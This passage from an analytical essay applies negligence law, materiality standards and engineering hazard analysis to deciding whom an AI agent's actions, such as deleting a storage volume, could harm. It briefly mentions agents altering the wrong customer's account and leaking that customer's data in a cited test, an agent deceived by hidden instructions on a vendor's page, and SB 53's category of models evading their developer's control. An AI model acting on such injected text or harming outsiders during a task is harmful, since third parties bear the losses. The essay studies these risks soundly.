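"Foreseeable" can depend on how hard somebody looked. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, supplied the best-known way to decide how much effort to expect. A barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 while her attendant was ashore, and sank. Hand had to decide whether her owner was careless to leave her unattended during working hours. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if:

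B < P × L

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Learned Hand decided that somebody should have been aboard the barge. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that his test differs somewhat from the one modern economists of law use, which normally compares the cost of a little more care with the loss it would prevent. The economists' test is better suited to an agent's search for people its actions could affect, because that search can always go on a little longer.

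Suppose that checking who uses the storage volume costs $25 of an engineer's time, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that deleting it would cause a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $4,000, or 160 times the cost of the check. Even a check that would detect only one existing user in a hundred would be worth running. If a check that would detect nine in ten finds no one, the chance that someone still relies on the volume falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the expected loss to about $400. Another $25 check might then be worthwhile, but a $500 investigation would cost more than the expected loss.

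As with the reviews of the purchasing agent's orders, L has to include outsiders' losses. If it included only the $1,000 the firm itself expected to pay, the expected loss would be $20, and the firm would skip the check to save $5.

P is harder to estimate, since nobody knows the chance of a hidden user before looking. A firm can start from its past deletions. If one in fifty of the disks that looked idle turned out to be in use, 2 per cent is a reasonable first estimate. A firm with no such records should hesitate to use a figure near zero, because a lack of complaints may only mean that the people affected never learned what had happened.

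Two rulings about a fire in Sydney harbour show how much the outcome can depend on the evidence. A ship, the *Wagon Mound*, spilled furnace oil, which later caught fire and damaged a wharf and two ships. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard Australian appeals, ruled against the wharf's owners, based on a finding that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1966 it ruled for the owners of the damaged ships, whose evidence showed that a fire was a small but real possibility. The low P did not excuse the crew, because stopping the spill would have cost them nothing, which put B close to zero.

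### The duty to inquire

People who could avoid responsibility by not knowing would have a reason not to ask. A federal statute came close to giving the Kinsman company such a reason, because it capped a shipowner's liability for faults outside the owner's "privity or knowledge". Four of the company's five ships were wintering in Buffalo, but its managers in Cleveland relied on a surveyor's approval of the mooring and never tried to find out about the weather or the harbour there. Friendly let the company keep the cap because the statute and earlier decisions required it, but he doubted the sense of treating an owner more leniently for being a few hundred miles away when communication was so fast.

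The neighbour principle avoids that problem by counting people the actor ought to have had in mind. For an agent, a context that happens to contain no names is the equivalent of the office in Cleveland. If one query would show that a billing company reads the volume each month, the firm cannot fairly say that nobody could have foreseen the failed reading. The query must cover a full month of use to catch that reading. If the firm has no old logs, it can wait a month to see whether anyone reads the volume, which would cost $90 in rent, far less than the $4,000 at risk.

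### Two rulings about oil

Courts have recently disagreed over how much of a project's downstream effects a public body must consider before approving it. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), a company wanted to produce oil for about 20 years at Horse Hill, in southern England. Its environmental assessment covered emissions at the site but not those from burning the oil, which would be far larger. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the county council's permission. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that the permission was unlawful, because the law required an assessment of the project's direct and indirect effects. The council could still have approved the wells after considering the full emissions.

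Lord Leggatt's majority judgment relied on the agreed fact that somebody would certainly burn the oil if the company extracted it. Refining the oil first did not break the connection between extracting it and the emissions from burning it. He contrasted oil with steel, which has so many uses that the later emissions depend on countless decisions by others. Lord Sales, dissenting, did not regard the emissions from burning the oil as effects of the project, and thought that national government was better placed than a county council to deal with them.

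*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the railway's own effects at length but did not fully examine the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. A lower court found the study inadequate, but the US Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that the Board did not have to assess separate projects upstream and downstream, even if they were foreseeable, and that courts should defer heavily to an agency's choice of where to stop its analysis. The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway because of what others did with the oil.

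The statutes and the judges' roles explain part of the difference. The British majority saw only one lawful answer on the agreed facts, whereas the American court left a range of answers to the agency. The facts also differed, because the Horse Hill oil would itself be burned, while the railway's wider effects depended on wells and refineries that other companies would decide to build or expand and other authorities would regulate. Kavanaugh accepted that some distant effects might still count, such as a project's own pollution travelling far down a river.

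An agent's actions can resemble either case. If it changes a shared software component that thousands of programs install automatically, the effect on those programs is about as certain as the burning of the oil. If it publishes a new component that other developers may choose to build on, what they build is more like the separate wells and refineries. But the American argument from authority applies poorly to agents, because an agent with no power over what a dentist does with an incomplete record can still choose not to move the record.

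### Should a better searcher have to foresee more?

An agent can read a year of access logs much faster than an engineer can, which suggests that the law should expect more foresight when an agent acts than when a person does. The argument's premise is that care includes finding out what one could learn with reasonable effort. The cases above support that premise well, although courts define reasonable effort loosely.

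Its next premise is that better instruments raise the standard for what counts as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugs responsible for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios with which their masters would have heard the forecasts and taken shelter. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Hand ruled that an industry could not lower the standard of care by being slow to adopt them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a standard summary of American law on civil wrongs, similarly treats above-average knowledge or skill as a circumstance to weigh in judging care. The comparison with an AI agent is strongest when the agent can look something up, because a radio receives forecasts made by others, while an agent often has to make its own prediction.

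The argument also depends on agents searching faster and predicting better. Their speed is easy to show, but their skill at prediction is less clear. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* describes agents as able to "predict and anticipate outcomes", but the passage is explaining what agents are and gives no measure of their accuracy. An agent may find every machine that connects to a disk and still miss a receptionist who downloads one file from it each spring. The sensible conclusion is therefore only that those responsible for an agent should have to foresee what it could easily have discovered with the access it had. This does not imply that agents are better at prediction in general.

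The cost of searching has fallen much faster than the cost of dealing with the results, and Hand's formula shows why that matters. Counting only the search, a check that costs one cent instead of $25 is worth running against a $200,000 loss whenever the chance of that loss exceeds one in 20 million, which would justify checking almost everything. If the search also wrongly flags one in twenty harmless deletions, and each flag takes $25 of an engineer's time to clear, the average cost rises to $1.26 and the break-even chance to about one in 160,000.

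A language model can also list five hundred imaginable harms for any action with little effort. If one of them happens, the list will look like proof that the agent foresaw it. This is a new form of Friendly's problem of hindsight. The answer is to ask whether the evidence at the time showed a realistic probability of that harm. If the list itself counted as proof, a firm would do better to switch off the search and keep no list. Judging the firm by what a reasonable search would have found removes most of that incentive.

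Searching can harm the people it is meant to protect. An agent that opens 60,000 patients' records to find out who might need them invades the privacy of every patient. Looking at file names and asking the firm would usually be enough. The intrusion should be counted in B, along with the engineer's time.

The most serious objection is that a firm that must pay for its agent's mistakes, but not for the same mistakes by a clerk, may keep the clerk even when the agent makes fewer. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that computers that are safer than people should be judged under ordinary negligence instead of stricter rules. He expected computers eventually to set the standard for people as well. His approach would remove the legal disadvantage of switching to a safer machine. It would also mean that a clerk who skips a one-cent automated search might be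 as careless as an agent that skips it, which seems right when both can use the search.

### What each party can foresee

Deciding what an agent should foresee doesn't settle who is responsible when it fails to. Software has no money to pay damages, and Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), treat the people who design, deploy and use AI systems as the responsible parties. They would apply objective standards of conduct, so nobody would have to determine what a program intended. O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), go further and propose that the law place duties on agents themselves without making them legal persons. Such duties could guide an agent's design, but anyone injured would still need a person or company to pay damages.

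The agent, the firm that deploys it and the company that develops it have different information. The agent can see the particular disk's size and recent traffic, as far as its permissions allow. It may be the only one of the three that looks at the disk before deleting it. The firm knows its contracts with the clinics and could find out that the billing company reads the archive monthly. It also chose to give the power to delete storage to an agent with orders to cut costs. The firm does not need to predict which disk the agent will pick, just as Cardozo did not require anyone to predict the exact course of an accident.

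The developer has probably never heard of the clinics, but it may have reports from thousands of customers, from which it can learn that its agents tend to mistake rarely used storage for abandoned storage. Under Friendly's reasoning, not knowing the victims' names does not excuse a party that knows the danger and the kind of people it threatens. The developer can warn customers or make the agent ask before deleting. If it had no such reports and careful testing had shown no problem, it would have a much stronger case that it foresaw nothing.

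As with the mental-health chatbot, each party may see only its own part of the danger. On the Buffalo River, the grain elevator's superintendent telephoned a colleague at about 10:43 p.m., and the message reached the bridge crew through the Coast Guard and a fire station in about five minutes, but the bridge operator was apparently in a tavern. If the firm never tells its agent about the monthly billing run, the agent may be unable to infer it from a disk that shows no activity, but the firm cannot use the agent's ignorance as an excuse, because the firm had the calendar.

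## Which effects are large enough to count

Some effects are certain but too small to matter. If the agent deletes the storage volume, the cloud provider will lose $1,080 a year, but no sensible engineer would keep paying for the disk for the provider's sake. To exclude such effects, an assessor needs a test of size, which lawyers and accountants call materiality. An effect is material if it is severe enough, affects enough people or is hard enough to reverse to influence whether or how to act.

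Securities lawyers, human-rights specialists and the bodies that set reporting standards each developed a version of this test for their own purposes. They differ most over how to treat a serious harm that probably won't happen.

### Merger talks that might have failed

In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began meeting with Basic Incorporated, a maker of heat-resistant industrial materials, about a possible merger. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, saying that the denials had kept the share price down. The denials were unlawful only if the talks were material, and for most of that time nobody knew whether the talks would succeed.

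In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the standard from one of its earlier cases that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant. For an event that may never happen, the Court balanced the event's probability against its magnitude, an approach Judge Friendly had already applied to merger talks. In such talks, evidence of probability includes board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, while magnitude depends on the size of the companies and the premium over the market price.

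Suppose Basic's shares had traded at $20 and the merger had a 10 per cent chance of going through at $46. That chance would have been worth $2.60 a share, or 13 per cent of the share price, and few investors would ignore that. NYU Law's encyclopedia entry *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the test as multiplying probability by magnitude in this way. Blackmun wrote of balancing the two, which leaves room to give a disaster more weight than its odds alone would.

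Basic's lawyers wanted a clear line, under which talks would become material only once the companies had agreed on price and structure. Courts that used this line had argued that news of tentative talks could mislead investors, that secrecy helps deals succeed and that managers need a rule they can follow. Blackmun rejected all three arguments. He quoted another judge's remark that the first argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". He reasoned that secrecy might affect when a company has to speak, but not whether the talks were significant. He accepted that a clear line is easier to follow, but thought that a rule that always relies on a single fact will cover too much or too little.

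People who configure agents also like clear limits, because software can apply them easily. A firm might let its agent delete anything smaller than five gigabytes without asking. If the treatment notes of 60,000 patients take up 50 kilobytes per patient, they total three gigabytes, and the agent could delete them all without asking. Size limits work better for flagging large deletions for closer review than for exempting small ones.

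Blackmun's distinction between significance and the duty to speak also helps here. Calling an effect material means only that somebody must consider it. The firm could decide that the loss to the clinics is material and still delete the volume after copying the records elsewhere.

His standard needs one change before it can apply to agents. An investor who buys or sells shares bears the loss from his own decision, but when an agent deletes records, the loss falls on someone other than the party who decided. The firm might consider a patient's loss insignificant to its own budget. The standard for agents must therefore rest on the judgment of a careful actor who gives outsiders' losses their proper weight.

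### Scale, scope and remedy

The commentary to the United Nations Guiding Principles, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, judges the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), part of the European standards for company reports, uses and defines the same three factors. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how widespread it is, which for people can mean how many it hurts. Irremediable character is whether, and how far, anyone could restore those people to their earlier state.

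Any one of the three factors can make a harm severe. If an agent publishes one patient's HIV status, it harms only one person, but the harm is serious and permanent. If it overcharges 60,000 patients by a dollar each, the scope is large, but the harm to each patient is small and the firm can refund the money. An assessor who averaged the three factors could overlook the harm to the patient with HIV.

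How fully a harm can be remedied often depends on how the agent carries out the action. If the agent marks the storage volume for deletion but keeps it recoverable for a month, the clinics have time to object before they lose anything permanently.

For possible harms to human rights, EFRAG's standard puts severity ahead of likelihood, so a firm cannot rank a rare but fatal hazard below a frequent nuisance. This is stricter than the balance in Basic's case, where a low enough probability could outweigh even a large effect. But the rule does not establish how unlikely a harm must be before a firm may ignore it, so a firm using it alone would have to consider every fatal accident it could imagine. The foreseeability test provides that lower limit by requiring evidence that the harm is a real possibility.

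### Effects that never reach the firm's accounts

A company's accountants usually consider what could affect the company. EFRAG's European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) also require large companies to report their material effects on people and the environment, an approach known as double materiality. The financial half resembles the American test because it combines the likelihood of a financial effect with its size. The other half covers effects on the world, which can be material even if they never cost the company anything. The patients' lost treatment histories would therefore count, however little the firm had to pay for them.

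The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) revises the European standards but keeps double materiality. It follows a separate directive that reduced the number of companies that must use the standards. The revision appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September 2026 and cuts the mandatory data items by more than 60 per cent, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026). It takes effect on 10 November and applies to financial years from 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, though companies already reporting for 2026 can choose to use it early.

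These are rules about what companies report over a whole year, and they don't tell anyone how to act. Still, several of them would suit a decision about a single deletion:

- Companies need not search exhaustively or assess every possible effect, and should concentrate on areas where material ones are likely.
- They may count a safeguard against future harm only if it is already in place and they can reasonably assume it works. A backup that the firm plans to make next month would not count.
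- They may not subtract good effects from bad ones. The $1,080 saving doesn't make the clinics' loss any smaller.

The Commission also tightened the rule on immaterial information. EFRAG's draft said that companies did not have to report it, and the final version forbids them to, with some exceptions. EFRAG's standard explains that immaterial information can hide what is material. An overlong list of affected parties can do the same.

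### California's thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies both foreseeability and materiality to AI. Most of the law's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", quoted here from AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or to destroying or damaging property worth over $1 billion. The harm must arise "from a single incident".

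Frontier models are those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In the incident, such a model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
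- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definitions don't explain what "material" means, either for the risk or for the model's contribution to the harm. A developer therefore has to judge how likely the deaths must be before the risk counts.

These thresholds leave out most of what an ordinary agent could do to outsiders. Fifty deaths would fall below them, as would $900 million in damage. So would a thousand separate incidents costing $2 million each, although the total would be $2 billion. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law aims at catastrophe more than at immediate risks such as bias, misinformation or loss of privacy. Even if losing a dental record cost each of the 60,000 patients $1,000, the total would be $60 million, or 6 per cent of the threshold. The list of conduct also leaves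 out an honest mistake in following an instruction to cut costs.

The casualty threshold was a political choice. It was more than 100 people when a California Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill. Legislators had good reasons to set it high, since they wanted to put duties on a few large developers without burdening smaller companies. But an effect far too small to need reporting to the state can still be a good reason for an agent not to delete a file.

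### Harms too small to notice

If an assessor may ignore small effects, many of them could together do serious damage that no one considered. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers left one victim in severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* (Sanchez, 2014) quotes the passage in which the torturers have changed their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

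Each torturer could claim to have harmed nobody. Parfit thought this was a mistake in "moral mathematics". His answer, as Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains it, is that an act with imperceptible effects can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. She argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely various harms are and how bad they would be, deals better with tiny effects on large numbers of people.

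The appeal to a set of acts is harder to apply to a variation with only one torturer. The victims are about to suffer from natural causes, exactly as much as 999 shocks would hurt them, and one person adds the last imperceptible shock. The result is the same as before, but nobody else has done anything wrong. Parfit at first believed that this person acts wrongly too. If so, a tiny harm must count for something even when nobody else is adding to it. An agent that sends a few more requests to a website already struggling with ordinary visitors is in a similar position.

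### Ten harmful deletions a week

Deletions are usually easier to reason about than imperceptible shocks, because most do no harm at all and a few do harm that anyone would notice. Suppose that a developer's agent runs in 10,000 deployments, that each makes one deletion a week, and that each deletion has a 0.1 per cent chance of harming somebody outside the firm that uses it:

10,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 10 harmful deletions a week

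That is about 520 a year. Yet each firm has roughly a 95 per cent chance of having none in that time, so nearly all will conclude from experience that the agent is safe. Only someone who can see many deployments, such as the developer, is likely to notice the problem.

The cost of checking every deletion grows as fast as the harm, so multiplying both by 10,000 does not make the checks worthwhile. If each harmful deletion costs outsiders $5,000, the expected loss from one deletion is $5, which is less than the $25 cost of a check. Across all the deployments, the checks would cost $250,000 a week and prevent at most $50,000 of expected harm.

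The larger scale does change which other precautions are affordable. Suppose the developer could prevent half the harm by spending $200,000 on a delay that makes deletions reversible for a month. Leaving aside the cost of extra storage, the delay would save outsiders $25,000 a week and cover its cost in eight weeks. If a single firm paid for the same feature for its own agent, the saving would be $2.50 a week, and covering the cost would take more than 1,500 years. Someone who looked only at individual deletions would correctly decide against the check but never think of the delay.

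The average of ten a week can also mislead, because the deployments may all use the same model and fail together. If the failures were independent, the chance of a week with none would be about one in 22,000. But if a faulty update arrives once every hundred weeks and causes a thousand harmful deletions at once, the average is still ten a week. The developer could then see no harm for nearly two years before it happens, so a precaution that relies on people noticing early failures would be useless.

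### The single act and the policy

These figures raise the question of whether to judge the size of one deletion or of the policy of deleting that way. The case for judging the policy is stronger for software than for people. A torturer can say that the other 999 make their own choices, but a developer that decides how its agent should treat idle disks is deciding for all 10,000 deployments together, and can't excuse the harm in one by pointing to the others.

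But a policy's average effect can be a poor guide to a particular case. If the agent has confirmed that a disk is blank, the ten harmful deletions elsewhere are no reason to keep it. And even if deleting idle disks does very little harm on average, one of them might hold the only copy of a hospital's records.

The result also depends on how the policy is described. In this example, deleting idle disks causes ten harmful deletions a week, but deleting only those that belong to dental software firms, and only on Tuesdays, might cause one in several years. A firm that wanted its conduct to look harmless could keep dividing its policy into narrower ones until the effects of each were too small to count. EFRAG's standard for company reports warns that separating effects that share characteristics can hide something material, as can combining effects that don't.

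A sensible way to draw the boundary of a policy is to group all the actions that the agent would handle the same way on the same evidence. If it can't tell an abandoned disk from an archive that somebody reads once a month, deletions of both belong to one policy, whatever the firm calls them. If the agent learns to check a month of access logs, deletions of disks that pass the check form a new, safer group.

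An effect should count if it is material either in a single case or in total, but the response should depend on which. If one deletion could do serious harm, the agent should stop and ask about it. If the harm is large only in total, the developer or the firm can change how the agent handles every deletion, since stopping at each one would cause the approval fatigue that Shi and DiFranzo describe.

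### The joint test

Together, foreseeability and materiality make a joint test, reasonable and material relevance. An agent or the people responsible for it must consider a party before acting if an effect on that party is both reasonably foreseeable and material. The test combines established ideas from negligence law, securities law and human-rights practice. As a procedure, it has six steps:

1. Describe what the action will change, and identify the group of actions that the agent would handle in the same way on the same evidence.
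2. Search for parties the change could reach, with an effort proportionate to the stakes. Keep each effect that the evidence shows to be a real possibility.
3. For each effect, judge how bad it would be for one party, how many parties it would reach and how far anyone could put it right. Count only safeguards that already work.
4. Weigh that size against the probability. Keep any risk of death, serious injury or similarly grave harm to people that passed step 2, even if it is unlikely.
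5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the whole group of actions.
6. Consider every party that remains. Change the action, ask someone who knows more, or go ahead and record why.

For the storage volume, the cloud provider drops out at step 4 because its loss is certain but tiny. The clinics and their patients stay because there are many of them and nobody could restore the archive. The billing company is harder to decide. One failed reading would be a nuisance if the company could get the same data elsewhere, but otherwise it may be unable to bill for work the clinics have already done.

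Steps 3 and 4 require judgment, so two careful people could disagree about a borderline case. The steps at least help them find where they disagree. One may think the harm is less likely, or may be counting a safeguard the other doesn't trust.

### A rival, a lost minute and a hospital

Suppose a purchasing agent finds a cheaper supplier, and its owner moves a contract worth $2 million a year. The rival that loses the contract closes down. The loss was foreseeable, severe and hard to reverse, so on size alone the rival would pass the test. But competition could hardly work if buyers had to treat every seller's lost business as a reason not to switch. Under Beckers and colleagues' idea of a default level of welfare, this loss differs from others of its size because a seller has no right to expect that customers will stay. EFRAG's list of the people whom companies typically affect includes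 workers, communities and consumers, but not competitors.

The rival's loss therefore doesn't bear on whether to switch, so it is not material in the sense used here. That conclusion depends on what people are entitled to expect, which nobody can work out from probabilities and dollar amounts. The loss may still bear on how the buyer switches, such as whether it gives the notice its contract requires. If the new supplier won the business by deceiving the agent, as with the hidden instructions on a vendor's page, the rival's loss counts in full.

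Now suppose an agent restarts a login service at midday, and a million people each lose a minute. Together they lose about 16,700 hours, or nearly two years, worth about $333,000 at $20 an hour. Philosophers disagree about whether such a total matters much. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* discusses the related question of how much force people may use against someone who would do a tiny harm to each of a great many victims, and suggests that killing that person might be permissible in some cases. Other philosophers find it hard to believe that any number of lost minutes could be as bad as one death.

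The agent's owner rarely has to settle that dispute. The number of people affected is enough to put them on the list, and restarting the service at three in the morning instead may have no downside. The dispute matters only if waiting would put someone in serious danger, and then most people would accept the lost minutes. Some effects are also worse than the average. If one user in 100,000 is trying to reach a medical record in an emergency, ten of the million have far more than a minute at stake, and the assessor should consider them separately.

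In the last case, an agent is about to update a server, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that a hospital will lose a critical system. The loss is foreseeable if that figure came from records of similar updates, or from logs that show the hospital's system using the server. The danger is then small but real. If someone made the figure up while listing conceivable disasters, it is no reason to stop.

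The risk is also material. If losing the system would cost $50 million, the expected loss from one update is $5,000, which would pay for a good deal of checking. Patients could die, so the risk would stay on the list even if the expected cost were lower. An agent that performed the same update every week at 500 hospitals would carry out 26,000 updates a year, and two or three hospitals would lose a critical system. Before each update, the agent should ask the hospital to confirm that its backup works, and should not count an untested backup.

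## How engineers trace who depends on what

Before anyone can judge how badly a server update could affect a hospital, someone has to find out that the hospital uses the server. Engineers have several ways to search for such connections, which differ mainly in whether they start from a part that could fail, a loss that people would not accept, the site of a chemical leak or a change to a program. An engineer using only one of them would find some of the people who depend on the dental firm's storage volume and miss others.

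### Starting from a part that fails

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of a system's parts. For each part, an analyst records the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. *MIL-STD-1629*, a US military standard, separates these into local effects, effects at the next higher level and end effects on the whole system. The analyst also notes how severe the failure is, how someone would detect it and what would compensate for it.

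Suppose the storage volume disappears. The local effect is that the files on it are gone. At the next level, the appointment software can no longer open archived records. The end effect is that a receptionist who looks for an old treatment history gets an error message.

The analysis stops there because the analyst chose the appointment software as the system. The patient and the billing company are outside it. An analyst could choose a larger system, such as dental care in 40 clinics, but would then need to know how dentists use old records.

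According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, the method is mainly used to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic failure of the system. One analyst can carry it out, and it should reveal hazards with an electrical or mechanical basis. An agent's mistaken deletion has no such basis, because the agent, the disk and the cloud provider's software all work as their makers intended. The analyst will therefore include the deletion in the table only if they think of it as a kind of failure.

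As with the mental-health chatbot, checking parts one at a time can miss problems that arise between them. Thomas (2018), an engineer at MIT, gives an example from aircraft landing systems. Engineers had installed duplicate sensors to detect weight on the wheels, simulated each kind of sensor failing, and confirmed that the software acted only when several sensors agreed. They still missed a problem because it arose from how the software, the hardware and the outside conditions interacted.

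### Starting from a loss

Nancy Leveson, also at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to deal with accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. It says a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", a definition the Eclipse Foundation reproduces in its own safety documents. The handbook's examples include deaths, pollution, damage to a reputation and leaks of sensitive information.

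Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. For the storage volume, they might go like this:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent. One loss is that a patient gets the wrong treatment because a record is missing.
2. Model the control structure, which means who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The manager instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to the cloud provider's software and receives a report on disk usage.
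3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a loss in some circumstances. Deleting a volume that somebody still reads is one.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe command could come about. The usage report might cover only a week, while the billing company reads the volume once a month.

The fourth step leads to the same precaution as the duty to inquire, a usage log that covers at least a full month.

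STPA considers outsiders much earlier than FMEA does. In an aircraft example from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, the first loss is death or serious injury to passengers "or people in the area of the aircraft", so the analysis includes people on the ground before anyone examines the parts. STPA also suits systems that consist only of information. SAE, which publishes engineering standards, lists site reliability engineering among the uses of its STPA standard, with an online map as an example of a process that is "pure data".

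But the analysts must already know the stakeholders, or at least imagine them, to list the losses. If the firm's engineers write down only lost revenue and a damaged reputation, they can complete all four steps carefully and never mention a patient. The billing company is even easier to overlook. It would enter the analysis if someone invited it to the meeting in the first step or included it in the control structure in the second.

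### Drawing a circle around the worst case

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to plan for a worst-case release. As part of this, the owner estimates how many people live within reach of the release, without needing to know who they are. The owner first calculates how far the substance would spread before diluting to a set limit, the "endpoint", and draws a circle of that radius around the release. According to the EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?*, the owner must then estimate the number of residents inside the circle to two significant digits, using the latest census or better data.

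The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining offsite impacts—population* also requires the plan to note any schools, hospitals, prisons, parks and large commercial, office or industrial buildings in the circle. Its companion rule, *Defining offsite impacts-environment*, requires the owner to list the sensitive natural areas there.

The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the choice of radius greatly affects how many people fall inside. In a region with 1,000 residents per square mile, a one-mile circle contains about 3,100 people and a 25-mile circle about 2.0 million. The EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint* sets no required limits on the distance, though the agency's calculation tool reports only distances from 0.1 to 25 miles.

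A cloud of gas would drift with the wind, so most people in the circle around the plant would escape any particular accident. The owner counts them all because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow, and this way the count misses few of the neighbours an accident would hurt. It does miss people farther away who depend on the plant, such as residents of a town 60 miles off that needs the plant's chlorine to treat drinking water.

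Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that a fault or a stolen password could damage. Physical distance means little for software, but permissions can set the radius instead. If the agent's credentials let it delete any of the firm's disks, the blast radius includes the records of all 60,000 patients, whichever disk the agent actually deletes. An assessor can work this out before the agent starts. The billing company would still be outside the blast radius, because it only reads from the firm's disks and stores nothing on them.

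### Following dependencies outward

Software change impact analysis starts from a planned change, which makes it the closest match to an agent about to act. Engineers represent the system as a graph, with a point for each item and an arrow from each item to whatever depends on it. A dependency is a relation in which one party or system needs another to keep working. The search then goes outward from the change:

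1. Put the changed item on a list.
2. Take the first item on the list that you have not yet examined, and look up everything that depends on it.
3. Add each of those to the end of the list, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have examined every item on the list.

Computer scientists call this a breadth-first search, because it finds everything one arrow away from the change before moving on to things two arrows away. If R₀ is the set of changed items and Rₖ is the set found within k arrows, then:

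Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : v depends on some u in Rₖ}

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. Step 3 keeps it from running forever when two programs depend on each other. The computer examines each item and arrow only once, so even a graph with a million arrows takes little time to search.

The list of dependents can become far too long to use. If every item has five dependents and none overlap, there are 5 items at the first level, 25 at the second, 125 at the third and 625 at the fourth, or 780 altogether. Most would probably be unaffected, because a program can depend on another without using the part that changed.

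It is often better to estimate the harm that a distant ring could suffer as a whole than to ignore the ring because each item in it is unlikely to be affected. Suppose that each arrow has a 30 per cent chance of passing a fault on. An item in the fourth ring then has only a 0.8 per cent chance of failing, but the ring has 625 items, so about five would fail on average, compared with 1.5 in the first ring. An engineer who looked only at the first ring would miss almost nine-tenths of the expected failures across the four rings.

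The search also depends on how engineers identified the dependencies. Programs often declare which other software they need, and engineers can examine code to see which parts call which others. Logs show which machines actually connected. Declarations go out of date, and a log omits any use outside the dates it covers. If a receptionist reads an old record to a specialist over the telephone, the specialist depends on that record, but no computer logs the dependency.

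### Precision and recall for the storage volume

Engineers can score the result of such a search with two fractions. Precision is the share of the parties found that the action would truly affect. Recall is the share of the truly affected parties that the search found:

precision = affected parties found ÷ all parties found

recall = affected parties found ÷ all affected parties

Suppose deleting the storage volume would materially affect four groups: the firm, the clinics, the patients and the billing company. The agent begins with the dependency records. The firm's account owns the volume, the folders carry the clinics' names, and an old configuration file lists the reminder service. Of these three groups, only the firm and the clinics are among the four affected, so precision is 2/3. The agent has found two of the four affected groups, so recall is 1/2.

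The agent next examines more than a month of logs showing who has read the volume, and finds the billing company. It then adds the patients, because they rely on the clinics.

| Evidence so far | Groups found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency records | Firm, clinics, reminder service | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Read log added | The same, plus the billing company | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| "Who relies on the clinics?" added | The same, plus the patients | 4/5 | 1 |

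The log shows no reads by the reminder service, but the service might still use the volume, perhaps by reading the archive once a year. The agent can keep the service on the list until someone at the firm confirms that it no longer needs the volume. Removing it would then raise precision to 1.

These scores are based on counting groups, and counting individual parties changes them greatly. The four groups contain one firm, 40 clinics, one billing company and 60,000 patients, or 60,042 parties in total. The dependency records list only 41 of them, so recall falls from a half to less than 0.1 per cent, while precision rises to 41 out of 42. Anyone who reports that a search has good recall should therefore say whether they counted groups or individual parties.

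A search tool can leave out matches without the agent noticing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test in which two customers of a retailer matched the same query. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, agents changed that customer's account and leaked its data. Both errors were less common when the lookup returned every match, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name. A lookup that asked for the user's street and checked it on the server avoided that leak, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched. An agent looking for the users of a disk could make a similar mistake if its tool returned only the most recent reader.

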